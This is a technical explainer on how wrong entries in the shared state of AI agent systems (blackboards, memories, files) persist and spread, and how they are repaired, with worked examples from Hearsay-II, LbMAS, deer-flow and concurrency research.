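# Corrupted shared state in AI agent systems: how wrong entries in blackboards, memories and files persist, spread and get repaired

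## What shared state is and how an entry in it goes wrong

AI agents that work on long tasks keep records, such as a plan, a list of findings, a half-finished file, a summary of yesterday's work or a note on what a customer prefers. Later steps and other agents on the same job start from these records. A record belongs to the system's shared state if it outlasts the step that wrote it and later steps, other agents or other sessions read it. An artifact is a single stored item in the shared state, such as a file, a table or a memory record.

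Some entries in shared state are wrong, for example because an agent misread a figure or because a fact went out of date, and the next reader usually has no reason to doubt them. An entry counts as corrupted when it is malformed, false, outdated or applied outside the conditions in which it was true, even if nobody meant any harm.

### What agents write down, and where

A language model takes in text and produces text, and by itself it keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding program that assembles the model's input, runs tools, tracks state and schedules checks. The model might output a request for a web search or a change to a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the task ends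 or the budget runs out.

In one call, a model can take into account only what fits in its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens are about 500 pages of text, and Claude Fable 5.1 has a window of 1 million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000. Either window holds roughly 2,500 pages, but tool output fills it quickly. Wang and colleagues mention runs of a simulated vending business that exceeded 20 million tokens.

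Trouble can also start before the window is full. An Anthropic engineering post on harness design reports that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills. The vending runs suggest that this is not the only cause, since their breakdowns did not coincide with a full window. Either way, an agent on a long job has to store information outside its window, and Anthropic reports that its Fable 5 model improves its outputs by using its own notes. Agents that share a job each have their own window, so one agent's finding reaches another only if it is sent or stored.

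Agents can keep shared state on a blackboard, a common workspace where they read entries and post their own instead of messaging each other. A shared memory store is a looser arrangement, in which agents search a database or collection of documents when they need something. Zhongming Yu and Jishen Zhao warn on the blog Computer Architecture Today that without coordination, agents overwrite each other, read stale information and rely on inconsistent versions of the same fact. In their experience, most real systems combine private working memory with a few shared artifacts.

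Agents often pass work to one another through ordinary files. Anthropic's post on harness design describes a coding system in which a planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds the software and an evaluator tests it. One agent writes a file, and another reads it and answers in the same file or a new one. The system's designer kept fine technical detail out of the planner's specification, out of concern that a mistake there would cascade into the software.

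When an agent's history grows too long, the harness can replace it with a running summary from which the agent continues. Engineers call this compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted agent service, points out that the choice of what to keep is irreversible unless the full text survives elsewhere, and that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. The service therefore records every event in a log outside the context window, so the agent can go back and reread it. A more drastic option is to clear the window entirely and start a fresh agent from a handoff file. The new agent then depends on whatever the old one wrote there.

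Long-term memory outlasts the task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent state, lists several kinds of such state, including records of past events, facts, preferences, reusable skills and ledgers of open tasks. These go wrong in different ways. A fact that was true last month may be false today. Over many harmless turns, a preference for fast checkout can become permission to skip confirmation on a purchase. An agent may replay a skill after the environment has changed, or resume a job that somebody has cancelled. A summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on tests of general recall. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it or recovering from its errors.

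### Writing, storing, reading

All these places fit one small model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, developed it to study how an agent applies one user's convention to another user, but it describes a lone agent on a long task equally well. At step t a user u submits an input x, and the agent produces an output y and perhaps some actions a. The system then updates the shared state S:

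S(t+1) = W(S(t), u, x, y, a)

W stands for whatever does the writing, which may be a plain file save or a second model that composes a summary. A later step, with its own user and input, gets only a view of the stored state:

z = R(S, u, x)

R might be a search that returns the few closest records, or a routine that pastes the latest summary into the window. The agent then computes its next output and actions from u, x and z. In this model, the past affects the later step only through z, so the original web page, conversation or spreadsheet has no effect unless R returns it.

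An agent that buys supplies makes an error in writing if a supplier quotes 12 dollars for a box of ten and the agent records 12 dollars per unit in its plan file. The same kind of error occurs when the agent makes up a price without opening the quote, or when it records the price correctly but a compaction later drops the words "per box".

Now suppose the agent recorded the price correctly and the supplier raises it on Monday. Nothing in S has changed, yet the entry is false. The model has no term for the outside world, which is why this kind of error is easy to overlook; Yu and Zhao note that the freshness of an agent's memory depends on such things as the version of a code repository or current permissions. (Another agent's careless overwriting also damages an entry in storage, but in the model's terms it is simply one more write.)

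Errors in reading leave the stored entry accurate. For example, a stored price may hold only for orders above 1,000 units, but a step that orders 50 gets the price without that condition. Or a search may return last year's record because its wording matches the query better than the current record's does. Yang and colleagues describe the general pattern as systems that preserve an artifact but not the conditions under which it was valid. Reading errors can be hard to separate from writing errors, because the condition may have been lost when the entry was written but caused a mistake only when the entry was read.

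The right repair depends on where the entry went wrong. A check when the entry is written can catch the misread quote but not Monday's price rise. Correcting the stored record doesn't help if the search keeps returning a different one. Provenance methods, which trace a bad entry and remove what came from it, also depend on where the entry went wrong.

The notation also gives a test for harm, which is to run the later request once on a state that includes the entry and once on a state without it. If the result is worse with the entry, and the entry is the cause, the later work is contaminated.

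### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable computers settled much of the vocabulary long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as the part of a system's total state that may lead to a later failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of the error, and a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. For the purchasing agent, the misreading of the quote is the fault, the wrong number in the plan file is the error, and an order with the wrong total is the failure.

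A corrupted entry is therefore an error, and it can sit in storage for a long time without causing a failure. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent until something detects it. They add that some errors do no harm, because no later service needs that part of the state or because something overwrites it in time. A failure in one component can also cause an error in another. If a planner hands the purchasing agent a wrong file, the planner has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the purchasing agent, which causes a new error in the purchasing agent's own state.

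Other fields use "error" and "fault" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which a fault is the manifestation of an earlier error in software. For agents, Wang and colleagues keep the older order, in which a fault leads to an error and the error leads to a failure.

Conventional defences against damaged data work well, but they do little to catch a wrong price. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and an accidental change to the file will almost certainly change it. A format check might confirm that the price field holds a positive amount. The plan with 12 dollars per unit passes both, because the file hasn't changed since the agent wrote it and 12 is positive. Wang and colleagues write that "an intact item can still be wrong", since its correctness depends on where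 it came from and what it means.

A check can catch the mistake only by comparing the entry with something else, such as the supplier's quote or an old invoice. This is one reason Wang and colleagues want stored evidence to keep its source, version and uncertainty through every summary. A summary that turns "not checked" into "verified" changes the meaning without leaving any visible sign of the change.

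The wrong price is a silent error, one that raises no exception, passes format checks and looks like normal work. Agents catch silent errors less often than explicit ones. In tests with deliberately faulty tools that Wang and colleagues cite, the detection rate was 91% for explicit errors, compared with 59% for wrong values that looked plausible.

Honest corruption and memory poisoning can do the same damage, but in memory poisoning an attacker plants the entry to cause harm later. Avižienis and colleagues likewise separate malicious from nonmalicious faults by the aim of whoever caused them.

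### How long and how far: a wrong unit price

Persistence and reach measure the effects of a corrupted entry. Persistence is how long the entry, or an error derived from it, stays in use, counted in steps, summaries, tasks or sessions. Reach is the number of later steps, artifacts, agents or users that the entry affects. An entry can be high on one measure and low on the other. For example, a false note that one agent consults every day for a month has high persistence but little reach beyond that agent, while a bad entry on a busy blackboard may mislead twenty agents within a minute and then disappear.

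A constructed example shows what governs both. The plan file holds 12 dollars per unit, and purchasing steps read it one after another. At each read there is a chance d that the reader notices the mistake and corrects the file before using it. Otherwise the reader places an order at the wrong price. If d is the same at every read and each read is independent of the others, the probability of exactly k wrong orders before the correction is (1 − d)^k × d, and the expected number is

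(1 − d) / d

The average is 9 wrong orders at d = 0.1 and 1 at d = 0.5. Some mistakes last much longer than average, since at d = 0.1 a mistake still has a 12% chance of surviving twenty reads. Better checking also helps most where checking is worst. Raising d from 0.1 to 0.2 prevents five wrong orders on average, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 prevents a third of one.

Wang and colleagues do a similar calculation that includes failure. At each step in their model, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails permanently with probability 0.05. About one run in ten survives 100 steps if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about six in ten if they recover with probability 0.25 per step. These probabilities are illustrative, not measured, but as in the price example, the outcome of a long run depends heavily on the rate of correction.

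Both calculations treat each step as a new chance to correct the error, but copies undermine that assumption. Before anyone notices the wrong price, one step copies it into a budget table, another copies it into a draft order, and a compaction carries it into the running summary. Correcting the plan file then leaves three wrong artifacts. If all four have their own readers, each with d = 0.1, the expected number of wrong uses is 36 instead of 9. A careful reader who compares the plan with the budget table also finds that they match, which looks like confirmation, so d falls for the very readers who check. A later step that rebuilds the plan from the budget table can also bring the wrong price back after someone has fixed it.

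The other difficulty is that the readers resemble each other. Wang and colleagues note that copies of one model tend to share errors. A checker can also agree with a worker because both rely on the same stale source. Avižienis and colleagues call these related faults, which have a common cause and generally produce errors that the system's detection mechanisms cannot tell apart.

Suppose that in the price example d is 0.9 for half of all mistakes and 0.1 for the other half. The average chance of a catch at the first read is 0.5, and using that average in the formula gives one expected wrong order. The actual expectation is about 4.6, nearly all of it from the mistakes that are hard to see. If no reader of that kind can see a mistake, d is zero and further reads don't help. The wrong price then stays in use until the task ends, something happens to overwrite it, or outside evidence, such as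 an invoice or a question from the supplier, gives somebody a reason to check the quote again.

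## Blackboard systems: from Hearsay-II to language-model agents

The blackboard design comes from speech recognition. Between 1973 and 1976 a group at Carnegie-Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program that answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Speech signals are noisy and theories of speech are incomplete, so the designers assumed that every part of the program would post wrong entries on the blackboard. They wanted other parts to correct each error before it spread.

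### A board of competing guesses

In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe independent programs called knowledge sources. One cuts the recording into short segments and labels them with sounds, another proposes words from syllables, and another checks whether a string of words fits the grammar. A change on the blackboard triggers the sources that can use it, and they post entries in turn, without ever calling each other.

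Each entry is a hypothesis about one stretch of the recording, for example that the word ANY runs from 0.24 to 0.49 seconds. It belongs to a level (segment, syllable, word, word sequence or phrase) and has a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Links connect it to the lower-level hypotheses that support it, so a phrase points to its words. *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving* (Erman and Lesser, 1975) describes the original, more detailed design, in which each hypothesis had separate ratings for prior plausibility, support from below and support from above, plus a status such as "verified" or "rejected". Each link had a strength and could count against a hypothesis as well as for it.

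Two hypotheses at the same level that cover the same stretch of time are rivals, and both stay on the board. A scheduler estimates how useful each waiting action would be and runs the most promising one, so a weak hypothesis gets less computing time. Hayes-Roth and Mostow (1976) explain in *Syntax and Semantics in a Distributed Speech Understanding System* that the weaker hypothesis is kept because it may be the correct one. The initial pass proposed only about 75% of the spoken words. Weaker hypotheses were often correct at the word level, where a correct word ranked on average about 4.5 among some 20 wrong rivals.

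### A wrong word with the higher rating

Erman and colleagues trace how the system processes one question: "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The first pass puts 90 words on the blackboard. Four of them are correct, and ANY and FEIGENBAUM are missing.

At step 11 the program tries to extend "are", which has a rating of 97. The grammar allows 292 next words, and a comparison with the sound rules out 277 of them. Among the remaining 15, REDDY (the surname of one of the designers) gets the top rating, 85. The correct word, ANY, gets 65. The next two steps build "are Reddy", rated 91, and "are any", rated 86, so the wrong reading is now rated above the correct one at two levels.

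The scheduler postpones work on both phrases because neither new word has a high enough rating. The program instead works backwards from the end of the sentence, extending "and Feldman" to "Feigenbaum and Feldman" and then to "by Feigenbaum and Feldman". At step 23 it looks for words that could come before "by" and finds ANY already on the blackboard, in the right place. Step 25 joins the two correct pieces into a complete sentence with a rating of 85.

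"Are Reddy" still has a score of 91, so the program keeps searching. It stops work on several dozen weaker rivals and tries to complete this one. Its best extension is "are Reddy cited by", which scores 80, but the only word the grammar allows next matches the sound with a score of just 30. "Are Reddy or" scores 79 and "are Reddy and" scores 78. At step 38 the search has stagnated, and the program accepts the correct sentence.

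REDDY thus stayed under consideration for 27 steps. Eight of those steps built on it or tried to extend it, producing five wrong phrases, none of which appeared in the answer.

REDDY's own rating never fell. It lost because the longer phrases that contained it scored below the correct sentence. Erman and Lesser (1978) explain in *Hearsay-II* that the final version never revised a rating or deleted a hypothesis. New evidence took effect only through new hypotheses. A version from January 1976 did revise ratings. In an example from Hayes-Roth and Mostow, the word "about" creates an expectation that a topic will follow, which raises the rating of "beef" once another source has proposed it. The change then passes along the links to whatever "beef" supports. The January 1976 version got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a 250-word vocabulary, but the designers replaced so much afterwards that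 this figure is no evidence against revising ratings.

The final Hearsay-II system, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, got the meaning wrong in 9% of 23 new test sentences. HARPY, another program from the same university, did better on the same task. Erman and colleagues attributed this partly to tuning and partly to HARPY's speed, which let it keep poorly rated partial answers longer and made it less likely to drop the correct one.

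### LbMAS: one round of posts and checks

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, rebuilt the design with language models. In their system, LbMAS, a model first generates one to three expert roles to suit the question. These experts work alongside a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner and a decider. Each agent runs on one of two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen-2.5-72B, which the system picks at random. A control unit, also a language model, reads the board and selects which agents act in each round. The selected agents read the whole board and post one after another, which avoids concurrent writes. They have no memory of their own, so no agent can access a message once it is removed from the board.

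Suppose a supplier charges 12 dollars for a box of ten, and the question is how much 200 units cost. One expert posts 2,400 dollars and another posts 240. The critic's prompt instructs it to list wrong or misleading messages, identify who posted them and explain the mistake. The critic might object that the first expert ignored the box size. Its objection is added to the board as another message, but the 2,400-dollar answer is not removed.

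The conflict-resolver names the two experts and their contradictory messages, but it isn't prompted to say which is right. The experts discuss the contradiction in a private part of the board, and each posts a new message. The cleaner then lists messages as useless or redundant, and the system deletes them. If the decider finds enough information on the board, it gives the final answer. Otherwise a new round starts, up to a limit of four rounds. If the decider still hasn't answered by the end of the last one, every agent proposes an answer and the system picks the one most similar to the others.

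Across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, LbMAS averaged 81.7%. The best competing multi-agent system in the main comparison, Chateval, averaged 80.6%, and a single Qwen model that reasoned step by step averaged 80.1%. On MATH, which contains competition-style problems, the single Qwen model scored 76.4%, compared with 72.8% for LbMAS.

Han and Zhang never removed the critic or the conflict-resolver, so how much these roles contribute is unknown. They did test a cleaner that marks messages instead of deleting them. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 84.4% on MMLU (general knowledge), from 54.0% to 53.5% on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and from 72.6% to 71.0% on MATH. These drops amount to nine questions out of 1,140, one out of 198 and eight out of 500, too few to show that deletion helps. Without the control unit, accuracy barely changed, but the system used about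 three to four and a half times as many tokens.

More rounds of mutual checking didn't reliably help either. When Han and Zhang raised the limit from four rounds to eight, accuracy rose by about two points on MATH and fell by three on GPQA-Diamond.

### What a later reader can tell about an entry

A knowledge source that read the phrase "are Reddy" on the Hearsay-II blackboard could also read the phrase's rating, find competing hypotheses for the same stretch of sound, and follow links down to the two words. It did not need to identify the source that had posted the phrase. In 1975, Erman and Lesser wanted sources to be independent in this way so that they could add or replace them freely.

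Unlike Hearsay-II, which kept an entry's lineage without needing the writer's identity, LbMAS records who wrote each message but not its lineage. The critic can tell whose message it is reading, but the experts' prompt asks only for a block of text, with no field for confidence, source or the earlier messages behind it. An expert may choose to give reasons, but if it doesn't, the next reader can't tell whether a price was copied or reached independently.

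In their 1978 retrospective, Erman and Lesser complain that the information stored with a hypothesis was too local. In the January 1976 version, a phrase could rest on one verified word, one partly verified word and one that no source had checked, and nothing in the phrase's own record showed this. Keeping such information current after every change, which is the kind of bookkeeping truth maintenance systems do, took a lot of work. A source could still find the evidence by tracing the links, whereas after an LbMAS cleaner deletes the 240-dollar message, a later reader can't tell that the experts disagreed.

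### When the higher stated confidence wins

A designer might add a confidence field to such a board and settle conflicts by keeping the entry with the higher stated confidence and dropping the other. At step 11 of the Hearsay-II example, this rule would have kept REDDY at 85 and dropped ANY at 65. The program might well have proposed ANY again at step 23, but neither word's rating had changed, so ANY would have lost again. Hearsay-II did favour high ratings in its final choice, but by then it was comparing whole sentences, and it had kept ANY long enough to build a sentence containing it.

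The rule works if the more confident writer is usually right when two writers disagree. Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. Agent A is right 90% of the time and states a confidence of 0.80. Agent B is right 60% of the time and states 0.95. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

A right, B wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

A wrong, B right: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

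When A and B disagree, A is right about 86% of the time (0.36 / 0.42), but the rule always picks B. The board ends up 60% accurate, instead of the 90% it would have reached with A alone.

Such a mismatch can easily arise even when agents report their confidence honestly. An agent that skims the quote and reads "12 dollars" sees no reason for doubt. A more careful agent notices the words "per box", wonders whether the box size has changed and states a lower confidence. Low confidence is an unreliable warning of silent errors in general, because the agent that wrote the entry didn't notice a problem.

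The rule can go wrong even when every stated confidence is accurate. Suppose three agents independently answer yes, each with an accuracy of 0.80, and one answers no with an accuracy of 0.95. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are (0.8 / 0.2)³ to (0.95 / 0.05), or 64 to 19, which makes yes about 77% likely. But the rule compares entries one pair at a time, so the no entry beats each yes entry and the answer is no. After that, only an entry with a stated confidence above 0.95 can replace it, so an overconfident entry can outlast any number of corrections stated with lower confidence.

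### Checkers that share a model and a board

LbMAS relies on discussion and agreement instead of stated confidence, but its agents can agree on something false. Han and Zhang report that all agents reached a consensus on 89.8% of the MMLU questions, but the system answered only 85.4% correctly. Assuming the system returned the answers its agents agreed on, they must have agreed on a wrong answer to at least 4.4% of the questions, or about 50, which left the conflict-resolver no contradiction to find.

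One likely cause is that copies of one model tend to make the same errors. Han and Zhang's runs with a single model are relevant, though they test the whole system, not just the critic. In the table, "alone" means one model reasoning step by step, and all figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Llama alone | Llama board | Qwen alone | Qwen board | Mixed board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
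| MMLU | 81.3 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 92.7 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 93.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 35.4 | 50.5 | 44.9 | 47.5 | 54.0 |
| BBH (dates) | 81.2 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 90.0 |
| MATH | 62.2 | 58.4 | 76.4 | 78.6 | 72.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.8 | 92.6 | 94.5 | 96.1 | 94.5 |

A full board of Llama agents, including the critic, did worse than a single Llama model on four of the six benchmarks. A board that mixed Llama and Qwen agents beat both single-model boards on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, which fits the idea that different models catch different mistakes. But the all-Qwen board beat the mixed board on both mathematics benchmarks, so adding a model that is weaker at the task can hurt performance more than the added variety helps.

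A different or stronger critic still reads the same board. Its training may help it catch an algebra mistake or a false statement about chemistry, but it can't check a supplier's price without the quote, and the agents in LbMAS have no tools to open one. The cleaner has the same limit, and its mistakes are harder to undo because the text it deletes may be the only evidence against the error.

Hearsay-II checked entries against outside evidence. When the grammar suggested a word, another source compared that word with the labelled segments of the recording, and these comparisons kept the system from building "are Reddy" into a convincing sentence. But in the final version, one source labelled all the segments in a single pass at the start, so a wrong label could distort every later check that used it.

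## Overwritten and malformed files when agents write at the same time

The agents in LbMAS post to their board one after another, so their writes cannot collide. Many other systems save time by letting several agents read and write the same file in parallel. One agent can then erase another's work even though neither has misread anything, and the file often looks normal afterward.

### How a budget of 100 ends at 80

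Suppose a file holds a budget of 100 dollars. Agent A is ordering paper for 30 dollars, and agent B is booking a courier for 20.

| Step | What happens | File afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads 100 | 100 |
| 2 | B reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | A subtracts 30 and writes 70 | 70 |
| 4 | B subtracts 20 from the 100 it read and writes 80 | 80 |

The file should hold 50, as it would if the agents had worked one after the other in either order. If B writes first and A second, it ends at 70. Database engineers call this a lost update. A parallel run is serializable if its result matches that of some one-at-a-time order, so this run is not serializable.

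A third agent now wants a chair for 60 dollars. It reads a balance of 80 in the file, works out that 20 will remain, and places the order. That decision is sensible given the file, but the three orders come to 110 dollars, so the true balance is minus 10 while the file shows 20. The balance in the file will stay 30 dollars too high after every later subtraction. Rereading the file doesn't reveal the error, because nothing in it shows that A ever wrote to it, so somebody has to add up the orders.

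Lost updates are an old problem, but agents make them more likely. An ordinary program reads a number and writes the new one back within milliseconds, whereas an agent may spend minutes generating text in between. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on concurrency in multi-agent systems, argue that this delay lies behind many failures that others blame on poor communication. As a rough illustration, suppose other agents write to the file at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that at least one of these writes falls in a gap of w minutes between a read and the write based on it is

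1 − e^(−w/10)

For a gap of two minutes the chance is 18%. For a gap of ten milliseconds it is about 1 in 60,000.

### The to-do list that vanished from deer-flow

Deer-flow, an open-source agent application from ByteDance, lost its to-do lists through a similar overwrite. An issue report from May 2026 describes a list that is visible while the agent works but disappears when the run ends. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced the loss and analysed the fix.

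Deer-flow runs on LangGraph, a framework in which the steps of an agent system, called nodes, read and update shared values stored under keys. By default, a new value replaces the old one. According to the project's regression test, a late node returned an update with an empty to-do field, which replaced the whole accumulated list. The node was probably not meant to clear the list, but under the default rule, an empty value erases what was stored even if it was meant as "no change".

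Unlike the budget example, this loss didn't require two simultaneous writers, since the node that cleared the list ran after the list had filled up. LangGraph raised no error. The loss was noticed because the interface had shown the list earlier in the run. A later session that loaded the saved state would have found no outstanding tasks, as if the job were finished. It is unknown how many runs and later steps the fault affected.

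Khan reproduced the bug without a language model. A short program put two items on the to-do list and then ran a node that returned an empty to-do field, and both items vanished. Khan then added deer-flow's own fix, and both items survived. The fix is a reducer, a function that combines the new value with the old one instead of overwriting it.

Khan also used a program that checks proofs about code to prove that no contribution can disappear if a key's reducer appends. The key's value always equals the initial list followed by every contribution in order. The proof applies to a model of LangGraph's update rule, and only to appending. A real to-do list also needs a way to remove finished or duplicate items, and the proof doesn't guarantee that any item is correct.

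The fix then caused a different failure. A ready-made component from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, declared the same to-do key with an incompatible type, and deer-flow's plan mode stopped with an error. Removing the reducer would have brought back the silent loss. Avoiding both failures requires all components to use the same definition of the key.

### What Khan constructed and what Khan found

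In Khan's hypothetical opening example, one agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books a flight for the 14th. The deer-flow bug, by contrast, came from running code.

Letta lets several agents share a block of memory, and its documentation warns that simultaneous edits can lose updates. Khan tested this on a real Letta server by asking four agents at once to read a shared plan and append their next step. Over six rounds, the server lost 18 of the 24 additions without reporting an error.

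How often this happens in everyday use is unclear. One form of the problem is a stale read, in which an agent works from a value that another write has since changed. Khan ran a detector for stale reads on 600 recorded runs of existing multi-agent systems and found none, but few of those runs had agents reading and rewriting the same entries. In a test where a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, the detector flagged stale reads in 90 of 100 sessions.

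Some stale reads do no harm. In other test sessions, agents had made decisions after reading an entry that nobody had filled in yet. Khan reran those decisions with the missing value supplied. Reviewers, whose job was to assess the entry, changed their decision in all 43 cases. Engineers, who also had other information, changed theirs in 18 of 33. Editors, who wrote their text independently of the entry, changed theirs in none of 100.

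LangGraph catches one kind of collision. If two nodes write the same key in the same step and the key has no reducer, the run stops with an error. Khan found 34 outside code repositories with reports that mention this error. Silent collisions produce no error message, so a search like this would miss them.

### Broken files and files that only look whole

A program that saves a file may empty it before writing the new contents. Another program that reads the file before the write finishes may get nothing, or only the first part. If the file is in JSON, a common format for structured data, a missing closing brace makes it invalid, and the program that loads it normally reports an error. But a plain-text plan that breaks off after step six of ten is still readable, and an agent may take it for a complete six-step plan.

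The standard protection against half-written files is atomic replacement. The program writes a complete new copy under a temporary name, then renames it over the old file, so a reader gets either the whole old version or the whole new one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had this protection but still corrupted its configuration file when several sessions ran at once on Windows. The GitHub contributor 4RH1T3CT0R7 analyzed version 2.1.59 and found that the program emptied and rewrote the file directly when the rename failed, and wrote without a lock when it couldn't obtain one. A session that read a half-written file also didn't retry. *Claude Code v2.1.61 Fixes Config File Corruption on Windows* (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the problem in February 2026 with proper file locking.

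A file can also be complete and still not parse. ActaVerba, in *Kilocode CLI Race Condition*, reports that parallel copies of Kilo Code, another coding agent, left a configuration file with duplicate closing braces. This can happen when a shorter text is written over a longer one and the end of the old text remains after the new. A plan file damaged this way causes a visible error when parsed, and a schema check, which compares a file with a required structure, would also reject it.

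A program can hide a visible fault by the way it responds to it. If it treats an unreadable plan as empty and then saves its own changes, it replaces the damaged file with a valid one that is missing nearly all of the plan. On the blog Spikelab, a developer describes ten Claude Code sessions that shared one git index, the file that lists what the next commit will contain. In the developer's reconstruction, one session briefly moved the index while saving it, and another session found no index and created a new one that listed a single file. The new index was valid, but a commit made from it would record every other file in the project as deleted.

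*Persistence can remain stale running or hit SQLite lock under stress* (2026), a deer-flow issue report, describes a similar mix of visible and hidden failure. Long runs with large writes ended in a database error, "database disk image is malformed". The server's log recorded the failure, but the interface could go on showing the run as active, so a person or agent that checked only the status would wait for a run that had already failed.

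When two agents write the same key in different formats, whether this causes an error depends on how different the formats are. If one agent stores the budget as the number 50 and another as the text "fifty dollars", the next subtraction will probably fail. If one stores 50, meaning dollars, and the other stores 5000, meaning cents, calculations run without an error, but an agent that reads 5000 as dollars could approve spending up to 100 times the real budget. A type check catches only the first conflict. Catching the second requires storing the unit with the number. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) lists a check for consistent formats in a travel planner, where all agents must give locations in the same form, either coordinates or addresses.

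### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair for the budget is a single writer. One process owns the file, and the other agents send it changes ("subtract 30") instead of new totals. It applies them in turn and reaches 50. However, changes have to wait in a queue, and all work on the budget stops if the owner does. If the agents work out the totals themselves and send 70 and 80, the file will still end up wrong, even though the owner writes them one at a time.

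A lock lets only one agent write at a time. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described agents that coordinated through a shared file with a lock. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others updated the file without acquiring it. Even when locking worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. In Khan's tests with three agents handling support tickets, locks raised the cost of a session by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

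Version checks avoid the waiting. Suppose the file holds a budget of 100 and is at version 7. A writes 70 on condition that the file is still at version 7, and the file moves to version 8. When B tries to write 80 on the same condition, the write fails. B then reads 70, subtracts 20 and writes 50. The comparison and the write must happen as one operation, or another agent could change the file between them.

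When the store refuses a write, the agent has to repeat work, and estimates of how much differ widely. Khan found that extra token use grew in proportion to the share of refused writes, at a little over one repeated generation per refusal. If the store refuses one write in ten, token use rises by about 11%. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter version, in which a conflict forces an agent to restart its whole task, on ten tasks designed to cause conflicts. This used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time, and took longer. Much of the difference probably comes from how much work an agent has to redo after each conflict.

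Checking only the file being overwritten also misses some conflicts. In one measured run from Lyu and colleagues, agent A had to repair every service that was running a faulty software image. It listed three. Agent B then copied the faulty image from one of them into a new trial deployment, and A repaired only the three on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial deployment still had the faulty image and would have caused no alarm until it received traffic. The agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each its own area to write in would not have helped. A version check would have caught the problem only if it covered the list that A had read.

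Lyu and colleagues' proposed system, CoAgent, notifies an agent when something it has read changes and lets the agent decide which of its actions to redo. Compared with running one agent at a time on the same ten tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and had correctness within 5%. The method depends on the model's judgement, and in tests with a cheap model, the agent misjudged whether a change mattered in 5% of trials.

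Agents can also work on separate copies and merge them at the end. Yang, Li and colleagues cite a coding test in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, agents sharing one copy scored 55.5%, and a single agent scored 57.2%. But merging tools compare lines of text. If one agent renames a function while another adds code in a different file that uses the old name, the merge succeeds and the program breaks. Prose is even harder to merge than code. Chroma's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* reports that an early version of the company's shared memory merged agents' notes in this way and threw away more finished work than anything else its developers tried.

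Atomic replacement takes little work, but it doesn't stop one agent from overwriting the other's update to the budget. A replaces the file with a complete copy in which the budget is 70, and B then replaces that with a complete copy in which it is 80.

An append-only log keeps both changes. The agents add the lines "minus 30" and "minus 20" instead of storing a total, and a reader computes 100 − 30 − 20 = 50, whatever the order of the lines. But the log grows, and readers must either replay it or trust a separately maintained total.

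*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to record each intended action in such a log, and the system must approve the action before it runs. In one test, the experimenters stopped an agent after it had computed checksums for 1,184 of 2,000 folders. A second agent read the log, checked the output file and finished the other 816 without repeating any. In a 30-second task, the log took up less than 80 kilobytes, most of it the agent's standing instructions.

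LogAct assumes that only one agent acts on its environment, and Balakrishnan and colleagues leave coordination between agents to future work. If A's log contains "write 70" and B's contains "write 80", both logs are accurate but the budget is still wrong. Someone could discover the lost 30 dollars from the logs, but not from the file alone.

Transactions deal with jobs that fail halfway. SagaLLM uses a database pattern called a saga, which pairs each step with a compensating step that reverses its effect. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if a train booking fails after the system has booked a flight and then a hotel, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

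This avoids holding locks for the whole job, but Chang and Geng accept weaker isolation, so other agents can see and use the intermediate results. Suppose A takes 30 from a budget of 100, B then takes 20, and A's order fails. The compensating step must add 30 to the current balance, which gives 80. If it restores the 100 that A first read, it erases B's deduction. Cancellations can also carry fees, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't really be undone.

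### A well-formed falsehood passes every check

Suppose A's paper costs 300 dollars, but A misreads the invoice as 30. A reads the current version of the budget, subtracts 30 and writes 70. The version number matches, the new file is complete and in the right format, the log records the change, and the transaction commits. None of these mechanisms compares the figure with the invoice. Khan explicitly excludes such errors, assuming that the agents are not adversarial and treating an invented value as a separate problem from the timing of writes.

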